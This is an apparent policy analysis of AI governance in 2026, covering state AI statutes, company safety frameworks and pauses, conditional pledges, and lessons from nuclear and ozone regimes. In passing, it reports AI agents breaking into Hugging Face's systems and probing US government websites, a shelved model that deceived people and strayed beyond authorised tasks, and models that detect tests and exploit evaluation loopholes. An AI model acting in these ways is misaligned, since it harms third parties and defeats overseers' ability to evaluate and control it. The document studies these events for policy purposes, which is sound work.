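| Export controls on two models, June 2026 | Action by a department under existing law | A decision by the department | Lifted after 19 days |
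| California's SB 53 | State statute | A vote in the state legislature and the governor's consent, or a federal law | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | The same | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU law | A new law agreed by the Parliament and member governments | Partly in force, some duties postponed |

One of the two orders has been revoked, while none of the three statutes has been repealed. This is weaker evidence that statutes last longer than it appears. Biden's order lasted 448 days, and SB 53 had not reached that age by early December 2026, even counting from its signing. The party that passed each state law still controls the legislature that could repeal it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but a change of governor alone would not undo SB 53.

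The failed attempts at pre-emption are better evidence. A president and congressional leaders who opposed state regulation spent more than a year trying to remove it but could not get a law passed, even though their party controlled both houses. The same president revoked Biden's order in one day. The difference comes from how many people had to agree, as it does with adjustments to the ozone treaty.

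The two institutes survived even though their legal form let any minister close them. They probably lasted because they cost little to run, companies cooperated with them, and governments of both parties wanted to know what the models could do. Security officials could use that information even when their political leaders disliked regulation. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill can lose access to a model even if no rule changes.

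### The Hugging Face break-in as a triggering event

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) were being tested on their hacking skills when they broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It was sudden, it had a named victim, and outsiders could trace it to one company, all of which help an event reach the political agenda.

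It did not cause the return of federal oversight, which had begun the month before. The administration completed its framework in August, as the June order already required. The Center for American Progress did use the recent hacking incidents to argue for legislation and mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Congress had passed neither by the November election.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit may make internal documents public, as the PFAS lawsuits did, but that usually takes years. California filed it 13 days after the midterm elections, so it cannot have influenced them.

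The break-in itself does not seem to have been a major campaign issue either. According to WilmerHale, the AI concerns that candidates of both parties raised were job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters can see these problems in their own households. A politician who won votes by promising cheaper electricity has little mandate to spend money on preventing loss of control over AI.

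### Whether AI moved votes in November 2026

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins. WilmerHale counts 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few results outstanding. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to Democrats appealing to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Several winners mentioned the subject on election night. Sherrod Brown, elected to the Senate in Ohio, told supporters "I do not work for data centers", one of many such remarks quoted in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026).

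Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, takes the opposite view, judging that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The evidence from the ballot measures is direct, because voters approved more than 30 restrictions on data centres. Neither side offers a study of how individuals voted in the congressional races. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Democrats could have gained many seats even if AI had not been an issue. Hashim's view is safer until somebody compares districts where candidates campaigned on AI with similar districts where they did not.

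Election results can change AI policy even if AI did not decide them. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the AI industry, lost the only competitive race it entered on election night, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less as a result. One race is weak evidence for that, especially in an election that went so heavily one way.

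### What the new Congress can and cannot do

Congress can investigate without the president's support. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, and the incoming head of the House oversight committee has already advised targets to "Lawyer up", according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). The chairs could demand the secret framework for frontier models. The law firm cautions that subpoenas are difficult to enforce and that most disputes end in a compromise. AI safety will also compete for attention with other technology scandals. In late November, the newest entry in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a list of planned inquiries, concerned the chipmaker Nvidia.

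Passing a new statute is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would have to win over five Republicans. Trump can then veto the bill (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. By WilmerHale's count, that would require another 34 votes in the House and 12 in the Senate, even if every Democrat was in favour.

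Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it, because a defeated president may want new advisers and AI companies have begun to soften their opposition. Hashim made this forecast the morning after an election, when expectations tend to be high.

Such a law would give federal oversight the protection it has lacked since 2023. But any federal bill is likely to pre-empt some state laws, which could weaken protection in the states. Hashim expects narrower pre-emption than in the Frontier Act. If the pre-emption were broad and the federal duties weak, Congress could replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act with weaker rules in a single vote.

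## How AI companies' safety commitments have fared under competition

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow their own safety plans. But the companies write those plans themselves and can change them, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law is therefore only as strict as the promises companies choose to make while competing for customers, researchers and investors.

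### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary promises at a summit in South Korea, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the original signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

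Most frameworks use if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, the company has to add stronger protection against misuse and theft before releasing it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 12 companies with a safety framework, so about eight of the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments apparently lack one. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, which the company denied.

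### What the frameworks allow if rivals do less

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, all reserved the right to loosen their rules if competitors were less careful:

| Framework | When the company may loosen its rules | What it has to do if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, it could consider "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" | Consult government authorities and, as far as possible, make the case for it publicly |
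| Anthropic, October 2024 | If another developer passes a threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival |

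These clauses have some logic, because a careful company's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals have been careless, and it gains commercially from concluding that they have. Anthropic also widened its exception within a year, from a rogue state to any competitor. Of the three later clauses, OpenAI's is the hardest to abuse, because the company has to announce publicly when it uses the clause.

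### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. According to GovAI, the policy's central promise was that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had some effect. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the policy's threshold for help with weapons. But on 14 May, eight days before the release, it had narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by certain employees with access to systems that handle the model. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists a revision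 on that date.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company had not felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent, mainly through regular public reports on the risks of its models.

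Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who argued for the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2024 clause confirms this. But readers commenting on the post on the forum LessWrong disputed whether earlier descriptions of if-then commitments had made this clear. One quoted a promise to delay development "if needed" and found it odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

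According to Time, Anthropic promised in the new policy to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The condition about being ahead makes sense because a company that slows down holds back the most capable models only if it is in the lead. But Anthropic's own leaders judge whether both conditions are met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

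The reports that replaced the promise have had a mixed start. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in November that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could speed up other developers. The precaution is sensible, but it prevents the public from checking METR's conclusion.

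In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

### A promise to pause and $895 billion in spending commitments

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 shows what a long pause would now put at risk. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, an operating loss of $567 million, and a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes. The company had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mainly on computing and infrastructure.

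At the third quarter's rate, that is about 13 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it did that summer, it would be less than three years of revenue by late 2027. Anthropic can therefore probably afford these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, which depends partly on releasing better models.

Fixed costs make a pause more expensive. If Anthropic had lost a tenth of its third-quarter revenue and its costs had stayed the same, its operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion, four times the actual loss. A company that rents computers by the month can cut its spending during a pause, but one with long contracts has to keep paying.

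Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). New shareholders add to the pressure to grow, although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh its mission against profit. The listing may also make its statements about safety more reliable, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research, a judgment based on what it expected from future models.

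OpenAI chose to stay private for now. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

### The pauses of 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, because each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That month, OpenAI halted the training of its latest models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

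On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to one immediately, giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The other two, common limits among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments, depended on others. Within nine hours Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the general idea. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their call would otherwise look like a bid for favourable regulation.

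OpenAI stopped training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model did not meet company standards in tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

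Anthropic's turn came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three measures:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, a step also reported by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause lasts until its filters against misuse improve.
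- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

The pause on releases gives up sales and reduces the risk of customers misusing a model, but the company can still use its strongest models internally. Anthropic itself told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The training delay and the 14-day wait address the risk from internal use more directly.

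### How much time the measures buy

Lifland (2026) estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate delays to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Amodei wants the law to require the longer waits in the table.

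| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
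| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

On these figures, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits, because the rest of the company's research continues. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Even then, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

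These estimates are uncertain, and the two sets don't confirm each other because they come from the same model. Lifland thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, that could be worth more than a few days' delay.

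Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He is comparing it with the gaps between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay can seriously weaken Anthropic's position against competitors and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

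### When a conditional pledge works

A simple example shows why companies that would all prefer to slow down may not do so. Suppose two equally matched companies are deciding whether to pause for a year. A company that pauses alone loses 6 units of business, of which its rival gains 5. If both pause, neither loses customers to the other, and each loses only 1 from delayed sales. The lower risk of a catastrophe is worth 1 to each company if one of them pauses and 5 if both do. The table shows one company's result compared with both carrying on:

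| | Rival carries on | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company carries on | 0 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Company pauses | 1 − 6 = −5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

Each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does, so both carry on and get 0, although each would get 4 if both paused.

A company can give its rival a reason to pause by pledging to pause only for as long as the rival does. The rival then gets a payoff of 4 if it pauses and 0 if it carries on. An unconditional promise to pause does not help, because the rival can carry on, take the customers and get 6.

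The pledge works only if each company can tell whether the other is keeping it. Suppose a rival pretends to pause but continues in secret, gaining at a rate of 6 a year until someone finds out and nothing after that. It comes out ahead by cheating if it stays hidden for more than eight months (6 × 8/12 = 4). In practice it would probably keep some of its lead after discovery, so inspectors would have to catch it much sooner. This is a good reason to put outside evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposes. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, so it has at least started to keep that promise.

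The clauses in the companies' frameworks let a company loosen its rules if rivals are careless, but do not oblige it to pause if rivals pause. A rival that pauses first still risks a payoff of −5. To change the rival's decision, a company would have to make a conditional pledge, stating in advance what it would stop doing, which companies would have to do the same and how everyone would check.

Competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

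Companies outside the agreement also limit how long it can last. Amodei estimates that American models ordinarily lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most, and argues that a longer slowdown among democracies would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years and would therefore require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, and much of their disagreement is about that.

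### OpenAI's shared limits and Anthropic's reply

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a conditional pledge. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would agree on a limit and raise it in steps, but would have to show adequate safeguards before each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

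Companies would need a common measure to set a shared limit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a perplexity that no company's model could go below.

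On 4 December Jared Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models.

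Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could probably count chips more easily than measure intelligence, although they would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is more specific than anything in the Seoul commitments, but neither company has yet promised to stop at a particular number if the other does.

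### Whether the restraint is real

OpenAI's decision to give up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that company standards can hold under pressure. The model was nearly ready to sell when OpenAI's tests found a problem, and no law required the company to hold it back. Anthropic's pause on releases also costs it revenue just after its shares began trading. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Amodei's essay describes moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which would be an expensive step to take only for appearances.

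Other evidence suggests that the companies restrain themselves mainly when they lose little by it or are under scrutiny. OpenAI's two training pauses both followed embarrassing incidents. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company can use the computers freed by a training pause to serve customers, so it gives up less by pausing. The same month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

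Berkowitz suggests that the companies also had a political motive, since voluntary restraint may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not choose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A general slowdown could help a leader keep its position, but a leader also has the most to lose by slowing down alone, which Anthropic did in November.

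Critics mostly object that the measures are too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude come between rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly. Amodei argues that Anthropic's good practices spread because recruits who turn down other companies tell them why. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but thinks that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race by racing ahead itself, and that the practices it spreads are still far from adequate.

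So far the companies have accepted delays of weeks or a few months, and no promise has clearly made one of them give up its competitive position. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause could have done so, but the company removed it before it led to a pause. The removal does not prove that the promise was insincere, since pausing alone might have achieved as little as Anthropic said. But it suggests that rivals and investors should not count on a company to keep a promise that would put it at a disadvantage if the company can rewrite that promise.

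The training delay will be hard for outsiders to judge. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. Even if training starts on schedule in January, that would not settle the question, because Anthropic might have met its higher standard in six weeks or lowered the standard to start on time. The embedded evaluators could report which happened, if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

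## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

If companies can rewrite their own promises, lasting limits on frontier AI will have to come from governments, which could copy several designs from the older programmes. Each design relied on a feature of its hazard, such as a small number of reactors or a gas that customs officers could identify. AI has only some of these features.

### What historical comparisons can show

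*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software, that private companies develop it and that people disagree about its risks far more than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely similar, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and shows which designs have failed. It can also make an ambitious proposal respectable.

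The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI treaty that froze the present ranking of countries could meet the same objection. But great powers seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb, so an international body for AI is harder to dismiss as unthinkable.

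Comparisons are probably most reliable as warnings, because one failure proves that a design can fail, but one success may have been luck. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which biases the selection towards positive answers. The selected works mostly concern weapons, arms control and reactor safety, and Hatz describes none that draws on nuclear waste disposal.

### Producer fees, independent bodies and consent

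The fee on nuclear electricity was easy to collect because there were few operators and they already metered what they sold. AI companies would be just as easy to charge. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would have raised $17 million from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 million over a year if revenue stayed at that level.

Deciding what the money should achieve is harder. Finland's waste fund has a target because engineers can estimate the cost of burying the fuel. Nobody can estimate the cost of making frontier AI safe, so a levy could pay for testing and inspection but could not guarantee that anyone makes it safe. Hatz describes no proposal for a producer fee. This is a gap because a fee would protect a testing institute from budget cuts. The money would have to go directly to the institute, or a legislature could withhold it, as Congress has done with the Nuclear Waste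 Fund.

To stay independent of yearly politics, a body needs a secure legal basis and its own income. The American and British AI institutes have neither, but nothing about AI prevents legislatures from providing both. Several works in Hatz's review propose a single outside regulator to audit developers or respond to incidents, modelled partly on the agencies that oversee reactors and aircraft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would begin by evaluating frontier models and work up to trial inspections of data centres. Critics answer that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

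Local consent worked for repositories because the burden fell on one place. A council could speak for the people who would live above the tunnels, and the company could look for another site if the council refused. People everywhere are exposed to a frontier model, and no council can refuse it for them. A town that turns away a data centre is still exposed to models trained elsewhere.

The nearest proposal comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which aims to develop technology with marginalised communities and to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*). That could work for software that a police force uses on local residents, but it would not protect those residents from a stranger abroad who uses a model to attack their hospital.

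### Chips as the equivalent of the CFC trade ban

The ozone treaty's trade ban depended on a small number of manufacturers and on goods that officials could recognise. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals. For AI, the closest equivalent is the advanced chips that companies use to train and run frontier models. Their supply is even more concentrated, and the Taiwanese company TSMC is the leading manufacturer.

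At present a country loses little by staying outside AI agreements. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 47 adherents to the AI recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the recommendation is not binding and gives them no special access to anything. Two proposals would change this by using chips:

- Under "Chips for Peace", which Hatz attributes to O'Keefe, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and together restrict essential inputs to countries that did not take part.
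- The Secure Chips Agreement, part of the same 2025 plan as the international agency, would apply the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons to the most advanced chips.

This is one of the more promising designs, but it has weaknesses. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect than uranium. A trained model is a file, and anyone who steals it can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train. Exclusion also does the least harm to countries that can supply themselves, as the ozone negotiators found with India and China. China, whose membership matters most, makes its own AI chips and so is among the countries best able to stay out.

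The purpose of trade restrictions matters too. Countries outside the ozone treaty could escape its trade ban by joining, and poorer countries received money when they did. Chip controls meant to keep a rival permanently behind give that rival no reason to join an agreement.

### The International AI Safety Report and the ozone panels

AI already has something close to the ozone treaty's expert panels. Governments at Britain's 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared scientific assessment, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government commissioned it, and the UK's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international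 organisations. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, which published its first report in July.

| | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol | Request from governments at a summit | UN resolution |
| Frequency | At least every four years | Two editions, 13 months apart | Yearly, with shorter briefs in between |
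| What governments do with the findings | Must use them to assess the treaty's limits | Nothing required | Discuss them at a Global Dialogue |

UNEP's *Article 6*, the relevant clause of the ozone treaty, requires members to assess their limits at least every four years and to convene experts at least a year beforehand. The plan for the first round gave a working group of governments the task of combining the experts' reports and drafting recommendations. By contrast, no government has to reconsider anything when a new edition of the AI report by Bengio and colleagues comes out. This difference matters more than the AI report's lack of policy recommendations, since UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* forbids the ozone technology panel to recommend policy as well.

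The panels also work from different evidence. Members of the ozone treaty can put specific questions to its technology panel, whose members include engineers who know the answers from their own factories. Bengio and colleagues synthesise existing research, but companies keep much of the best evidence about frontier models to themselves.

Bringing in company experts would also create conflicts of interest. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the UN panel's forty experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close links between the panel and donors who financed companies it has assessed. The ozone panels had conflicts of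 interest too, but companies with substitutes to sell had a reason to challenge their rivals' false excuses. AI companies have less reason to challenge one another because they sell much the same product.

The two AI assessments are also less independent than they look, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

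*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends the UN's climate panel as a model for assessing AI risks. The ozone panels seem a better model. Oweke notes that the climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each assessment and that governments have to approve its summaries, which has become increasingly difficult. A simpler improvement would be to require governments to review their AI rules within a few months of each new report.

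### A limit that changes on a schedule

Governments could tighten the limits on CFCs because they had a quantity to measure and each cut became easier as substitutes appeared. For AI, they could measure the computing power used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, would cap it at a level that some models had already exceeded. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. The commentary cites the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

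A fixed cap on computing becomes weaker as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. After four years, a developer at the cap could build a model that would have needed sixteen times as much computing at the start. To hold capabilities at their original level, the cap would have to halve every year too.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers the opposite problem of when to loosen a cap. None of the treaties Finke surveys, including the Montreal Protocol, specifies conditions for ending it altogether. An expiry date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected the cap to lapse could prepare to race as soon as it did. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might not accept its judgment. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation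 works out the conditions for resuming development safely.

The choice also determines what happens if governments do nothing. A cap that lasts until they agree to raise it stays in force, as limits do under the ozone treaty, while a cap with an expiry date lapses.

Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. A member could then respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice. Shorter notice makes an agreement easier to join but also easier to leave, so the agreement does less to solve the commitment problem.

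### Liability for AI

Liability changed PFAS manufacturers' behaviour only after lawyers had traced the chemicals, obtained internal documents and shown that people were ill. Some AI harms would be easier to trace, as the Hugging Face break-in was, and could lead to claims much sooner. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, 3M would have valued its $10.3 billion settlement at about $8.2 billion if it had been due in three years, but at only a small fraction of that when it was decades away.

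The worst AI harms could exceed what any company can pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets takes a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, because it would go bankrupt after losing its $100 billion.

Hatz cites Trout (2024), who looks to nuclear liability law as a model for AI. These laws often make the reactor operator responsible for accidents, limit how much it can owe, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Similar laws for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect AI companies and charge careless ones more. But a limit on liability leaves taxpayers or victims to bear any losses above it, which weakens the deterrent against the disasters that worry people most.

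### What makes AI harder to control

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and fair economic arrangements. The most serious difference with AI is probably the lack of an alternative. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold with a different gas, but much of the danger from frontier AI comes from the same abilities that make it useful. For example, a model that can find software flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. Finke describes a research agenda for AI systems with mathematical proofs that they meet safety requirements. Such systems could become a substitute, but they are still at the planning stage, so companies cannot yet switch to them.

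The benefits of AI are also large and immediate. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and many of them would notice a restriction the same day. DuPont could give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI.

Governments also want AI for military power, whereas none expected CFCs to decide a war. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins AI "wins" (quoted in Sinha 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Arms control shows that rivals can still agree on limits, but they need some way to check each other's compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that some members were able to break the Biological Weapons Convention because it had no formal verification procedure. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once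 both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

Danger from AI is also difficult to measure. Anyone with the right instruments can measure chlorine compounds in the air, but evaluators have to infer what a model might do from how it behaves in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release. Computing power is easier to measure but is only a rough guide to danger.

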